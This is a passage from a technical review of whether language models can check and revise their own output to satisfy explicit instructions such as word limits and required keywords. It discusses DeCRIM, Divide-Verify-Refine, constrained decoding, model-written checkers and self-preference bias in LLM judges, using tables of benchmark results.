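These gains are much smaller than the 23 points ChatGPT gained in the original CommonGen-Hard experiment. The tasks and models differ, but the contrast fits the view that much of the early gain came from supplying an instruction missing from the first request. The smaller gains also suggest that revision can still add a few points when the first request is complete.

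The last row shows that good rewrites were often available but the model failed to select them, which limited the method. With ten instructions, Llama gained 8.5 points when a program picked the best of five rewrites, about twice as much as when the judge picked. The judge, which was also Llama, was correct about individual instructions only 73% of the time. Adding its explanations to the repair prompt slightly reduced the gain from Detect+Repair.

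Even at the higher success rates, few responses follow every instruction. If each of ten instructions succeeded independently, raising the success rate per instruction from 66% to 70% would raise full compliance from 1.6% to 2.8%. Some of the remaining failures come from what Elder and colleagues call soft conflicts, pairs of rules that are possible but difficult to satisfy together, such as writing at least 300 words without repeating any. The more soft conflicts a request contained, the less often Llama satisfied its instructions, even after revision.

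### Other uses of the same effort

The simplest alternative to revision is to write several drafts from scratch and keep the best. Elder and colleagues tested this with the same judge and ten instructions. It used slightly less computation than sampling five rewrites, but it improved compliance by less. This comparison is close to the equal-computation test that Huang and colleagues asked for.

If 1.6% of drafts satisfy all ten rules, a program would need about 146 independent drafts for a 90% chance of finding one that complies. A revision can keep the six or seven rules that a draft already satisfies and work on the others.

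Real drafts aren't independent either. If 20% of drafts comply, five independent attempts should include at least one compliant draft 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). When Vasileva let a program accept any compliant draft out of five, the improvement was only about two-fifths of what this formula predicts. The wording varied, but the models tended to fail the same requests each time. Sampling can therefore enforce any rule a program can test, but only if the model sometimes satisfies it by itself.

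Constrained decoding takes a different approach and prevents violations while the model is writing. A model generates text one token at a time, giving each possible next token a probability. Before the choice is made, a program works out the set *A* of tokens that the rules allow. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest:

*p*′(*v*) = *p*(*v*) / Σ₍ᵤ ∈ *A*₎ *p*(*u*) for each token *v* in *A*

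Suppose the model has written "A man throws a frisbee in the park" and still has to use "dog" and "catch" within 12 words. For the next token, it assigns a probability of 0.6 to a full stop, 0.3 to "and" and 0.1 to "with". The program blocks the full stop because the two required words are missing, which raises the probability of "and" to 0.75 and "with" to 0.25.

Blocking the full stop keeps the sentence going, but it doesn't ensure that the required word "dog" appears. Methods for required words therefore usually develop several partial sentences at once and favour those that have already used more of the list. Even then, the program can't change the beginning of a sentence. The best available ending may be "and his dog catches", which uses all the required words and brings the sentence to exactly 12 words, but leaves out "it". Revision could delete "in the park" to make room for a proper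 ending.

| Rule | Several drafts, with a program choosing | Constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden words | Works if one draft avoids them all | Can guarantee it |
| Valid JSON | Works if one draft parses | Can guarantee it if the output isn't cut off, but can't make the contents correct |
| Required words | Works if one draft has them all | Can enforce short lists, sometimes with awkward sentences |
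| Exact length | Works if one draft happens to match | Can stop at the right count, perhaps in the middle of a thought |
| Funny tone | No program can test it | No program can tell which tokens to block |

A model can revise its output to try to meet any rule in the table, including the last, but revision doesn't guarantee that it will meet any of them. Constrained decoding also requires control over how the model chooses its tokens, and users of commercial models often have that control only for formats such as JSON.

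The two methods can work together. If a model satisfies each of eight rules 90% of the time, independently, it satisfies all eight in 43% of responses. If constrained decoding guarantees two of them, the figure rises to 53%, provided that the other six don't become harder to satisfy. Requiring JSON might make them harder. Anand and Chattaraj found that GPT-5-mini broke four of the seven other rules it had to follow by putting its whole answer in JSON.

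## The view that a program has to do the checking

A third view of self-refinement is that models revise fairly well but check badly. It builds on gaps like the one in Elder and colleagues' experiment, where revision helped about twice as much when a program chose the best rewrite as when the model did. If this view is right, a model that critiques its own drafts will improve them little, even on a rule as plain as a word limit, but will improve them a lot once a program reports the violations.

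*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes self-critique as circular because it works worse when the critic has the same blind spots as the writer. A model that misjudges a paragraph's length while writing it will probably misjudge it again on re-reading, whereas a program that counts the words will get the length right.

Two studies tested this view by changing what checked the draft while the same model did the revising. They mainly used small open models from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are far below those of current models, and the comparisons between checkers are more informative than the scores.

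### Decompose, critique, refine

Ferraz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) describe the first loop in *LLM Self-Correction with DECRIM*. It has four steps:

1. The model writes a draft.
2. A decomposer, usually a language model, turns the request into a list of single constraints.
3. A critic judges the draft against each constraint separately. If the draft satisfies all of them, the loop ends.
4. The model revises the draft, using the original request and a message that names the broken constraints.

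Steps 3 and 4 repeat up to ten times.

Ferraz and colleagues describe a request for a holiday-themed Twitter post that makes fun of humanity, promotes AI and has no hashtags. GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Mistral 7B all added hashtags, and GPT-4-Turbo's post ended with "#NoTagNeeded". DeCRIM would give its critic a separate question about the hashtag rule, whereas Self-Refine asks for comments on the whole draft. If self-checking fails only because prompts like Self-Refine's are too vague, DeCRIM's narrower questions should fix it.

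The main experiments used Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, a small open model from late 2023. The first request stated every rule and ended with "Make sure to follow all the provided constraints", so the later prompts added no new requirements. This largely addresses Huang and colleagues' objection to the original Self-Refine experiment. Mistral satisfied every constraint in 60.1% of IFEval prompts, with or without that reminder.

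The team built a second test set, RealInstruct, from requests that people had sent to AI assistants. It has 302 requests with 1,055 constraints, and only 6.3% of the constraints match any of IFEval's 25 types. Many constraints are about tone, audience or content, which a short program can't test, so GPT-4-Turbo scored the responses. The table gives instruction-level accuracy on both sets. A "perfect list" is the dataset's own list of constraints.

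| Source of the constraint list | Critic | IFEval | RealInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loop | None | 60.1% | 76.8% |
| No list (Self-Refine) | Mistral | 59.5% | 77.2% |
| Mistral | Mistral | 60.1% | 75.2% |
| Mistral | Mistral trained as a critic | 60.8% | 80.5% |
| Perfect list | Mistral | 62.3% | 78.5% |
| Perfect list | Mistral trained as a critic | 64.9% | 82.4% |
| Perfect list | GPT-4 | 68.2% | Not tested |
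| Perfect list | Program (IFEval) or GPT-4-Turbo (RealInstruct) | 80.4% | 93.7% |

On IFEval, the loop gained nothing when Mistral both listed the constraints and checked them. Even this estimate is generous, since the published figure for each loop comes from its best round. With a rule-based program as the critic, the gain was 20.3 points. Mistral did the revising in both cases, so it could fix many violations that it hadn't found by itself.

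The critics also differed in the share of non-compliant drafts that the loop repaired, after subtracting any it spoiled. With the perfect list, this share was about 6% with Mistral as its own critic, 12% with the trained critic, 20% with GPT-4 and 51% with the program. GPT-4 is a much stronger model than Mistral, but it achieved less than half of what a simple program did. Even with the program's correct reports, about half of the non-compliant drafts stayed non-compliant, which is the problem that Jiang and colleagues isolate.

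The top score in the RealInstruct column is weaker evidence because GPT-4-Turbo was both the critic and the scorer in the last row. Mistral revised its answers until the same model that scored them accepted them, so some of the rise to 93.7% could reflect GPT-4-Turbo's particular judgments. On IFEval, the same program also did both jobs, but its test largely defines what it means to satisfy the rule.

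### What the headline gains include

The paper's abstract reports that DeCRIM improves Mistral by 7.3% on RealInstruct and 8.0% on IFEval "even with weak feedback". These are relative gains; the absolute gains are 5.6 percentage points (from 76.8% to 82.4%) and 4.8 percentage points (from 60.1% to 64.9%).

These gains also depend on a perfect list of constraints. When Mistral made its own list, the same trained critic improved scores by only 3.7 points on RealInstruct and 0.7 on IFEval (about four of 541 prompts). Ferraz and colleagues consider a perfect list realistic because listing constraints is fairly easy and a dedicated model could do it. That is plausible, but Mistral's own lists were evidently not good enough.

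The weak feedback also depended partly on GPT-4-Turbo. To train Mistral as a critic, the team had GPT-4-Turbo judge Mistral's responses against 2,500 constraints and explain each judgment, for about $30. They then trained Mistral to imitate the explanations. The result is evidence that a small model can become a somewhat better critic with help from a stronger one.

The untrained critic did poorly in a separate test on 982 constraints from RealInstruct, about 81% of which the responses satisfied. The test measured F1 on violations, which combines recall with precision (the share of reported violations that are real). Untrained Mistral scored 21.9, the trained version 39.5 and GPT-4-Turbo 65.5. A critic that reported a violation every time would have scored 31.4, higher than untrained Mistral.

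### Better compliance, sometimes worse answers

Ferraz and colleagues also checked whether revision made the responses worse in other ways. They used another language model, Prometheus-2, to compare each revised response with the original draft. They ran each comparison in both orders and counted it as a tie if the model's preference changed with the order.

On RealInstruct, with the strongest critic, it preferred the revision in 33.3% of pairs and the original in 22.2%. On IFEval, it preferred the revision in 20.4% and the original in 30.6%. Every version of DeCRIM lost more comparisons than it won on IFEval, including the version with GPT-4 as critic, which won 13.8% and lost 34.6%.

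The team's explanation is that IFEval has harder constraints, some of them unachievable, and that many rounds of revision can damage a response. Another possibility is that some of IFEval's rules inherently make text worse. An answer without commas, for example, may be less pleasant to read, however skilful the revision.

### Does the loop need revision at all?

With an accurate checker, a model can also discard bad drafts and write new ones instead of revising. In another test, Mistral wrote up to ten drafts from scratch under varying prompts and settings, stopping at the first one the critic accepted. With the program as critic, this method scored 81.7% on IFEval, slightly above the 80.4% from revision. With Mistral as critic, it scored just below the 60.1% baseline.

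This is stronger evidence that models check badly than that they revise well. IFEval's prompts average only 1.4 constraints, so a fresh draft has a good chance of satisfying them all, and a revision has few satisfied constraints to preserve.

The ability to revise also varied between models. With the program's reports, the loop repaired about 45% of non-compliant drafts from Zephyr 7B but only 17% of those from Vicuna 7B. The case for revision needs to be tested on requests with more rules.

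### Divide, verify, refine

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) test this view in *Divide-Verify-Refine*. They created 6,000 requests, each with one to six constraints from 21 types, such as word limits, forbidden words and numbers of bullet points. Their method gives the model a set of checking tools, and most of the design is about turning a failed check into useful advice.

The model first splits the request into individual constraints and matches each to a tool. For "Include exactly 4 bullet points", it selects the bullet counter and sets its parameter to 4. The tools then check the draft. If the draft has only two bullets, the counter returns "The response only contains 2 bullet points. 2 more bullet points should be added." The team calls this message textual guidance. It gives the size and direction of the error as well as the broken rule.

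The model then repairs one constraint at a time, with up to five attempts. When a repair passes the check, the system stores the request, the old draft, the feedback and the new draft under that constraint type. For later repairs of the same type, the model gets up to eight stored cases as examples. The examples need to match the type because different rules call for different edits, such as cutting a draft that exceeds its word limit or adding a missing keyword.

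In one published example of a repair, a text about music had to have fewer than five sentences and at least three placeholders in square brackets, such as "[name]". The draft had six sentences, and the feedback was to remove at least two. The model deleted the last sentence and joined two others with "and", which left four sentences and exactly three placeholders. Deleting the last two sentences would have fixed the length but left only one placeholder. A good repair therefore has to account for rules that the feedback doesn't mention.

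### How much each kind of feedback adds

Zhang and colleagues compared their method with several others, which they adapted to the same task. In their versions, Reflexion has the model comment on its own response and try again, ReAct uses tools that report only whether the whole response complies, and CRITIC uses tools that also identify which constraint failed. The original CRITIC used an outside service to score a text for toxicity, so the results below compare kinds of feedback and don't rank the original methods.

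The main results are for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from 2024. The figures are instruction-level accuracy.

| Method | What the tools contribute | One constraint | Six constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single draft | Nothing | 90.5% | 25.3% |
| Reflexion | Nothing | 91.6% | 25.7% |
| Resampling | Choose the best of up to five drafts | 92.1% | 36.3% |
| ReAct | Whether the draft complies | 94.2% | 37.2% |
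| CRITIC | Which constraint failed | 93.8% | 43.2% |
| Full method | What to change, with past repairs as examples | 95.2% | 49.6% |

On requests with six constraints, self-reflection gained 0.4 points. A pass-or-fail signal alone did only slightly better than resampling, which suggests that the model made little use of being told that something was wrong. Telling it which constraint it had broken added six points, and the guidance and stored repairs together added another six. Removing either the guidance or the stored repairs lowered the score. Filling the store in advance from a separate set of requests made very little difference, since starting with an empty store gave 49.2%.

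Revision also beat resampling by 13 points here, unlike in the DeCRIM test. The number of constraints may explain the difference, since a revision has more to preserve when a request has six.

The full method's gain over resampling didn't come from more computing time. In a small timing sample of 20 requests with six constraints, Mistral 7B took an average of 32 seconds with resampling and 34 with the full method. On the main test, its accuracy was 6.3% with a single draft, 6.8% with resampling and 23.4% with the full method.

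The baseline was also reasonably strong, because Llama's first request included five solved examples. Without them, Llama satisfied all six constraints only 6.3% of the time. Including them weakens the paper's claim that Llama with the full method (49.6%) outperforms GPT-4-Turbo (42.6%), since GPT-4-Turbo had neither the examples nor the extra attempts.

A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, showed the same pattern, going from 35.9% to 36.1% with self-reflection and to 64.2% with the full method. On IFEval, a newer version of Mistral 7B went from 47.3% to 47.1% with self-reflection and to 60.4% with the full method. These results agree with the DeCRIM experiments, in which self-checking also failed.

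### Choosing a check is easier than doing one

Zhang and colleagues also tested checking directly by giving models a response and a constraint and asking whether the response satisfied it. Mistral 7B was right 53.1% of the time, Llama-3.1-8B 55.7% and Llama-3-8B 56.8%, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time. In one illustration, the model's feedback on a 125-word response was that it had 85 words and met the limit of fewer than 100.

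If errors were independent, a judge with Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy would produce an entirely correct report on six constraints only about 3% of the time. Llama-3.3-70B, the more accurate judge in Elder and colleagues' experiment, would do so about 15% of the time.

A model checking for compliance can miss violations or report false ones. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that models overestimated their own compliance, stating the constraints correctly in their plans and then breaking them in the code. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) describes a small audit that found the opposite error. People reviewed 20 outputs, half of which a model checker had marked as breaking instructions, and found that all 20 complied.

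Selecting tools was much easier for the same small models. Of the tools Llama-3.1-8B selected, 94.7% were correct, and it selected 87.5% of those it needed. But it chose exactly the right set for only 62% of requests. A constraint whose tool isn't selected goes unchecked, so the full method's 49.6% includes some losses from misreading the request. Llama-3.1-70B chose the right set for 86% of requests.

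A rough tool can help as long as its error isn't large relative to the limit. In a test with limits of 10 to 100 words, an exact word counter raised compliance from 68.2% to 88.0%, and a counter that was always off by 20 words still raised it to 82.7%. For limits of three to five sentences, a counter that was off by four barely helped, with compliance of 56.5% compared with 56.3% for a single draft.

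### Which rules gained most

The next table shows constraint-level accuracy for a single draft and for the full method.

| Constraint type | Mistral 7B, draft | Mistral 7B, full method | Llama-3.1-8B, draft | Llama-3.1-8B, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postscripts and placeholders | 76.4% | 88.9% | 86.3% | 96.3% |
| Keywords | 76.0% | 84.2% | 84.9% | 88.8% |
| No commas | 24.3% | 72.9% | 97.0% | 98.0% |
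| Letter case | 70.1% | 81.3% | 83.0% | 90.7% |
| Set ending or quotation marks | 81.3% | 90.4% | 84.1% | 91.9% |
| Format | 69.6% | 80.7% | 84.7% | 92.3% |
| Response language | 69.1% | 81.8% | 82.0% | 89.8% |
| Length | 50.4% | 73.2% | 68.6% | 83.6% |

The largest gain was for Mistral on the rule against commas, where accuracy tripled. The tool reported where each comma was, so the model had to do little more than delete them. Length constraints were the hardest type for Llama, and its accuracy on them rose by 15 points, more than on any other type. Zhang and colleagues suggest that length is hard because training data contain few length limits and a writer has to plan for a limit from the start. Counting is also hard for a model that reads text in tokens.

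Compliance with keyword constraints improved less than the optimistic view would predict. For Llama, the full method removed about a quarter of keyword failures and nearly half of length failures. The keyword category also covers forbidden words and how often a word or letter appears, so this is weak evidence about required words alone. Still, it suggests that violations of a simple lexical rule aren't always easy to fix, even when a program does the checking.

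The team found little change in fluency. For Llama-3.1-8B, a standard readability score went from 63.4 to 62.8, and coherence stayed about the same. These statistics don't measure how helpful an answer is, so they don't contradict the decline in quality that Ferraz and colleagues found on IFEval.

Most researchers who build refinement systems now seem to accept that checking needs outside help. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, reports that almost every new system it covers takes its critique from an external signal, such as running code or searching documents. But according to the survey, unaided self-correction still has some value for explicit, checkable constraints, and the small gains Vasileva found with newer models support this. The claim that a program *has* to do the checking is therefore too strong, even though a program does it far better in both of the studies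 above.

### When the model writes the program

There is a middle position between self-checking and an external checker. Many current models can write code and run it. Suppose a model has to describe a man, a dog and a frisbee in at most 12 words. It could check its draft with one line of Python:

`len(draft.split()) <= 12`

The model supplies its own feedback in the sense that it interprets the rule and chooses how to test it, without a person, answer key or second model. But the feedback also comes from outside the model, because the count comes from running the code and the model may not have been able to get it by reading. This isn't intrinsic self-correction by the definition used here, but it is a practical option for anyone whose model can run code.

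Running the code removes mistakes in counting but not mistakes in understanding the request. For example, the line above splits the text at spaces, so it always counts "well-known" as one word, even if the user would count it as two.

Models already write good checkers for common rules. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to write a Python script to check each of their 21 constraint types, and 20 of the scripts worked. The other, which tested whether a response had a title, failed when the title was blank. Each script only has to be written once, so a person can inspect it before anyone relies on it.

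The checking functions can also be tested automatically. In *Self-play with Execution Feedback*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2024) had a model write several checking functions and several test cases for each instruction. They kept a function only if it ran and gave the expected result on more than half of the test cases, and they applied the same threshold to the test cases. The model then translated each surviving function back into an instruction, and they discarded the pair if this contradicted the original. The back-translation gives some protection against a misreading shared by all the functions and tests, which could then agree with each other and still be wrong.

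Results are much worse when the checker has to deal with unfamiliar rules in varied wording. In *AutoPyVerifier*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) asked five models to write small sets of Python functions that predict whether a response passes IFBench, Pyatkin and colleagues' test with 58 new constraints. The first attempts had F1 scores of 26 to 41. These scores appear to average the F1 for passes and the F1 for failures. If so, accepting every response would score about 26 and rejecting every response about 40, which means most of the first attempts were close to useless.

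Pezeshkpour and Hruschka then ran a search in which a model saw examples of the checker's mistakes and edited the code. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the score rose from 29.4 to 81.5. Some edits fixed ordinary edge cases by, for instance, removing emojis before counting words and recognising answer options separated by slashes. The gains varied widely, and GPT-5.4 reached only 42.6. So it is realistic to expect 20 correct scripts out of 21 for a fixed set of clear rules, but not for whatever rules a user might invent.

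The improved checkers also helped with writing. When GPT-4.1 could run the best set of checkers on a draft before answering, its accuracy on IFBench rose from 34.7% to 51.7%. However, the search for these checkers had used 300 requests from the same benchmark. The model wrote the code but relied on labels from the benchmark's own evaluator, an external checker, to learn which responses were wrong.

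## Which violations a model notices in its own text

Without a program to check the text, a model has to find violations by reading, which works better for some rules than others. A single word can show that a text mentions a dog, but the model has to consider the whole text to tell that it exceeds 100 words. The small models in Zhang and colleagues' experiment judged compliance correctly only 53% to 57% of the time. Later models catch many more violations but often also report some that aren't there.

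### Looking up a word and counting words

Language models connect the parts of a text through attention. As the model processes a token, it compares that token with every earlier one and gives each earlier token *i* a match score *s*ᵢ. It then turns the scores into weights:

*α*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

The weights add up to 1, and the model takes a weighted average of the information stored at those tokens. This works well for finding a word. If one token matches "dog" far better than the rest, it gets nearly all the weight, wherever it is in the text. The comparisons happen in parallel, so a longer text doesn't need more steps.

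A weighted average is much less useful for counting. If "dog" occurs twice, each occurrence gets about half the weight, and the average is nearly the same as for a single "dog". A model could get around this by, for example, spreading its attention evenly over *n* words and one fixed marker, so that the marker's weight is 1/(*n* + 1). That weight falls from 0.50 to 0.33 between one word and two, but only from 0.0099 to 0.0098 between 100 and 101. It is therefore easy to estimate length roughly in one step, but hard to count a long text exactly. Real models have many layers and may combine several such methods, so this explains why counting is difficult but doesn't prove that it is impossible.

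Tokens also make length limits harder to check because they don't correspond one-to-one with words. A common word is usually one token, a rarer word may be several, and punctuation often has its own tokens. To check a limit in letters, the model must also have learned how each token is spelled, because it receives the token as a single unit.

The frisbee request from earlier shows the difference. It requires "dog", "frisbee", "catch" and "throw" and allows at most 12 words. Suppose the draft is:

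"A man throws a frisbee in the park, and his dog runs after it."

To find the missing keyword, the model has to check the draft for each of the four keywords. "Throw" (as "throws"), "frisbee" and "dog" are there, but no form of "catch" is. The model might still miss this if it accepts "runs after" as a match because the meaning is close, or if it finds "catch" in the request, which is in the same prompt. It has to search only the draft, which GPT-4 may have failed to do when it reported an "amazing" that was not in the restaurant review.

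To find the breach of the 12-word limit, the model needs to keep a running count from "A" at 1 to "it" at 14. If it receives "frisbee" as two tokens and the comma and full stop as one each, it has 17 tokens for 14 words. It must then count the two "frisbee" tokens as one word, leave out the two punctuation tokens, and compare the total with 12. If it undercounts by two, it will miss the breach.

A model can make counting easier by writing the numbers down. At each step, it then only has to find the last number and the next word, and add one. But this takes several tokens for every word of the draft, and a single skipped or repeated word still makes the total wrong.

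| Rule | What the model has to work out | Where it is likely to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Required word | Whether any word in the draft matches | A near-synonym, or the copy of the word in the request |
| No commas | Whether a comma occurs anywhere | A single comma in a long text |
| Set ending | Whether the last words match | Extra text or markup after the phrase |
| At most 100 words | Whether the total exceeds 100 | Totals close to 100 |
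| An even number of words | Whether the exact total is even | Any error of one |
| Exactly 82 characters | The length of every token, plus spaces and punctuation | Spelling inside tokens |
| Valid JSON | Whether every bracket and quotation mark closes in the right order | Deep nesting |

### How many violations models catch

If this account is right, models should judge length rules worse than word rules. The most direct support comes from *IF-CRITIC* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model to judge compliance. An earlier version did well on other checkable rules but had trouble with length, so the team used Python scripts to measure the relevant passages when preparing the model's training data. Leaving out that step lowered the average F1 more than leaving out any other single filter.

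The paper also tested general-purpose models as judges, giving each judge one constraint at a time. One of its test sets, the Chinese part of Multi-IF, has 1,220 checkable constraints, and code checks found that the responses broke 320 of them. The paper reports separate F1 scores for satisfied and broken constraints. These scores and the totals are enough to estimate recall and false-alarm rates.

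| Judge | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 93% | 5% |
| o4-mini | 90% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46% | 3% |

The best of these judges are good enough to be useful, which counts against the general claim that models can't check explicit rules. But they had two advantages: someone else had already split each request into single constraints, and the responses came from a pool of six models, so this didn't test how well models judge their own text.

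In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave their judges the harder job of deciding whether a response as a whole complies with its request. Their benchmark has 820 writing requests, each with two to ten rules and one response by GPT-4.1. Of the responses, 391 satisfy the whole request and 429 break at least one rule.

The team treats compliance as the positive result, so its "recall" is the share of compliant responses that a judge accepts. The next table converts the figures to recall on violations.

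| Judge | Method | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Short verdict | 19% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o | Short verdict | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3-Max | Short verdict | 42% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Short verdict | 73% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Short verdict | 88% | 29% |
| GPT-4.1 | Step-by-step prompt | 90% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | Debate between three roles | 73% | 15% |
| GPT-4.1 | Separate check of each rule | 81% | 13% |
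| GPT-4.1 | The same, with code for checkable rules | 95% | 5% |

Only the GPT-4.1 rows show a model judging its own writing. With a simple prompt, GPT-4.1 approved 736 of the 820 responses and missed 347 of the 429 violations. It wrote about seven tokens per verdict, too few to write down a count. Random counting errors alone would have produced many false alarms as well as misses, but GPT-4.1 raised only two false alarms. More likely, it hardly checked the countable rules and approved whatever looked right in tone and topic.

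These violations should also have been fairly easy to notice. The team usually produced a faulty response by removing one checkable rule from the request before GPT-4.1 saw it, so GPT-4.1 hadn't tried and failed to follow that rule. Total word count and words per sentence were among the rules the responses broke most often. One request required 540 words, and the response had 239.

With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4.1 wrote about 1,500 tokens per verdict. It missed only 41 violations but rejected 173 of the 391 good responses. Su and colleagues observed it both overcounting and undercounting, and report that it "tends to estimate the word count", even though it had space to count properly.

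Each verdict covers a whole request, so the figures don't give a separate error rate for each kind of rule. The last two rows come closest to showing the difference. When code took over checking the rules it can test, misses fell from 81 to 23 and false alarms from 49 to 18. This removed about two-thirds of the errors, so the checkable rules had caused more of them than tone and topic. Most of the 18 remaining false alarms were about tone or topic.

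All 23 remaining misses occurred because GPT-4.1 changed the response while passing it to the checking code, instead of copying it exactly. The code correctly approved the altered version, which met the constraints, but the original did not. When a model runs its own checker, the software should pass the draft to the code directly.

### Confidence and subtle errors

A model that can't reliably judge its own drafts might still be less confident about the bad ones, and a refinement loop could then revise only those. *Do LLMs estimate uncertainty well in instruction-following?* (Heo, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with small models of the time, including Llama 2, Mistral 7B and Phi-3. It used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen compliant response gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen non-compliant one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

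On IFEval, the models' stated confidence scored 0.50 to 0.53, so it was almost useless. Scores rose to between 0.64 and 0.71 when the errors were obvious, but were 0.52 to 0.56 for subtle errors, such as including only one of two required keywords.

These results complicate the lookup account. Confidence estimates were about equally poor for keywords and length, although a keyword should be much easier to check. The models may have been too weak for any difference to show, since scores near 0.5 leave little room for one. Models may also state a confidence level without carrying out the lookup, even when it would be easy.

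The number of violations seems to matter as well as their kind. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of noticing any given missing word, independently of the others. If ten words are missing, it has a 97% chance of noticing at least one (1 − 0.7¹⁰). It may therefore catch the problem in a draft that lacks ten words, then approve a revision that still lacks one.

### False alarms

We can use the earlier break-even formula to estimate how the two GPT-4.1 prompts would perform in a loop. We again assume that a revision repairs 70% of the violations the critic reports and breaks 50% of the good drafts it wrongly flags.

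| Share of first drafts that comply | After one round, short verdict | After one round, step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56.6% | 70.6% |
| 80% | 82.5% | 75.0% |

The step-by-step judge is far better when half the drafts violate the constraints, but it is harmful when most drafts comply. It breaks even when about 74% of drafts comply. If 95% complied, only about one in ten of the violations it reported would be real.

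A model that checks a word limit by estimating length will reject a compliant draft as readily as it will miss a violation. If the limit is 100 words and the model's estimates are centred on the true length with a standard deviation of 10%, it will nearly always catch a draft of 150 words. It will catch a 104-word draft about 65% of the time and wrongly reject a 96-word draft about 34% of the time. A model that has aimed for a limit tends to produce drafts close to it, where its estimates are least useful.

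Some false alarms come from disagreement about what the rule means. Su and colleagues' requests include lengths such as "around 500 words", and a judge has to decide how far from 500 a draft can be. A strict judge would reject drafts the user would be happy with.

Rao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What to Format and How*, found a case where self-checking brought almost no benefit even without any counting. Their benchmark has 500 tasks in which a model changes the formatting of a Word document, for example by making every section title bold. The model finds the right elements, calls a formatting tool and then goes through two kinds of check:

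- If the tool call fails, the software returns the error message and the model tries again.
- If the call succeeds, the software reads back the new formatting. The model judges whether it meets the request, and issues a corrected instruction if it thinks not.

The team grouped the tasks by which check had reported a problem and compared accuracy with and without the checks. Accuracy is the share of required formatting changes the model made correctly, and the table gives the difference in accuracy in percentage points.

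| What reported a problem | GPT-5 | Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | Qwen3-235B | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only a failed tool call | +6.10 | +2.78 | +4.41 | +1.42 |
| Only the model's own judgment | −0.88 | 0.00 | +0.08 | +0.68 |
| Both | +2.46 | 0.00 | +4.95 | −0.07 |

Retrying failed calls helped all four models. Re-judging finished work left accuracy about the same, though GPT-5 did slightly worse. A failed call is a definite signal from outside the model, much like the result of a program that checks a word limit. Most of the extra attempts happened without such a signal, because the model judged its own work inadequate.

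Rao and colleagues attribute the result to the models imagining violations in correct formatting and then making unnecessary changes. That fits the pattern, but they didn't count the false alarms, and part of the result could have another cause. Most mistakes on this benchmark came from choosing the wrong element. If the model makes a caption bold when it should have changed a title, the read-back will show that the selected text is bold. The check would then miss the real mistake, and any change it did prompt wouldn't fix it.

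### Overrating one's own drafts

So far, a miss and a false alarm have been two separate errors, but a model could also lean consistently towards approving its own work. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured this as the average gap between the score a model gives its output, *ŷ*ᵢ, and the true score, *y*ᵢ:

bias = (1/*n*) Σ (*ŷ*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)

For CommonGen-Hard, the score was 1 if the text contained every required word and 0 otherwise. In the notation used earlier, the bias is then (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) − *af*, the share of all drafts that the model wrongly approves minus the share that it wrongly rejects. The bias can be zero even when the model makes many errors of both kinds, so the team also measured how lopsided the errors were.

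In a test of ten rounds of self-refinement on 100 lists of about 30 words, roughly 40% of GPT-4's first drafts included every listed word, compared with about 2% of GPT-3.5's. GPT-4 started with the higher bias because its incomplete drafts lacked only a few words, which it often failed to detect. GPT-3.5's drafts lacked so many words that it easily detected a problem. By about the fifth round, 20% of GPT-3.5's texts were complete, and its bias rose sharply. Both models reported much more improvement than they made, and real progress stopped after about five rounds.

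Strict string matching in the scoring program may explain some of this gap. The program could count "run" as missing from a text that contains "ran", while a model might reasonably accept the inflected form. But that wouldn't explain why the bias grew from round to round.

The design of the loop could explain this. The loop accepted a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous text, so once the model wrongly gives an incomplete text a score of 1, no revision can replace it. Suppose the model notices 60% of incomplete drafts and repairs 70% of those it notices. Of 100 incomplete drafts, it wrongly approves 40, repairs 42 and leaves 18 for the next round. If these rates hold in every round, it eventually repairs about 51 and wrongly approves about 49, and extra rounds can't improve on that. Yang and colleagues' constant-rate model would predict that all 100 are eventually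 repaired, because it assumes the language model has a new chance to notice each fault in every round.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found the same bias in newer judges, which favoured their own outputs and those of models from the same family on IFEval. GPT-5 was the most biased, up to 20 times as likely to overestimate its own outputs as those of unrelated models. The mistake could still be rare, since an error rate of 2% is 20 times a rate of 0.1%. More reasoning effort didn't reduce the bias on IFEval.

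A model may overrate its own drafts because, while writing, it will have avoided many of the violations it can easily recognise. Those left over are disproportionately ones it has trouble noticing, and a related model may have the same trouble. The other main possible explanation is a preference for familiar style. When Xu and colleagues had models reword another system's translations, the models overrated the reworded versions more than the originals.

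Judging one rule at a time doesn't necessarily reduce self-preference. Judges in the 2026 study showed slightly more of it this way than when they saw all the rules together, possibly because a narrow question makes it easier to explain away a failure. Combining verdicts from a committee of five model families reduced the bias.

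## Whether a model can repair a violation that has been correctly reported

A loop can fail because the critic is wrong or because the model can't act on a correct report. Jiang and colleagues separated these causes by having a program list every remaining violation after each draft. Any failures after that occur because the model didn't repair a reported violation. The chance that a revision repairs one is *s* in the break-even arithmetic.

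### Nineteen models with a perfect critic

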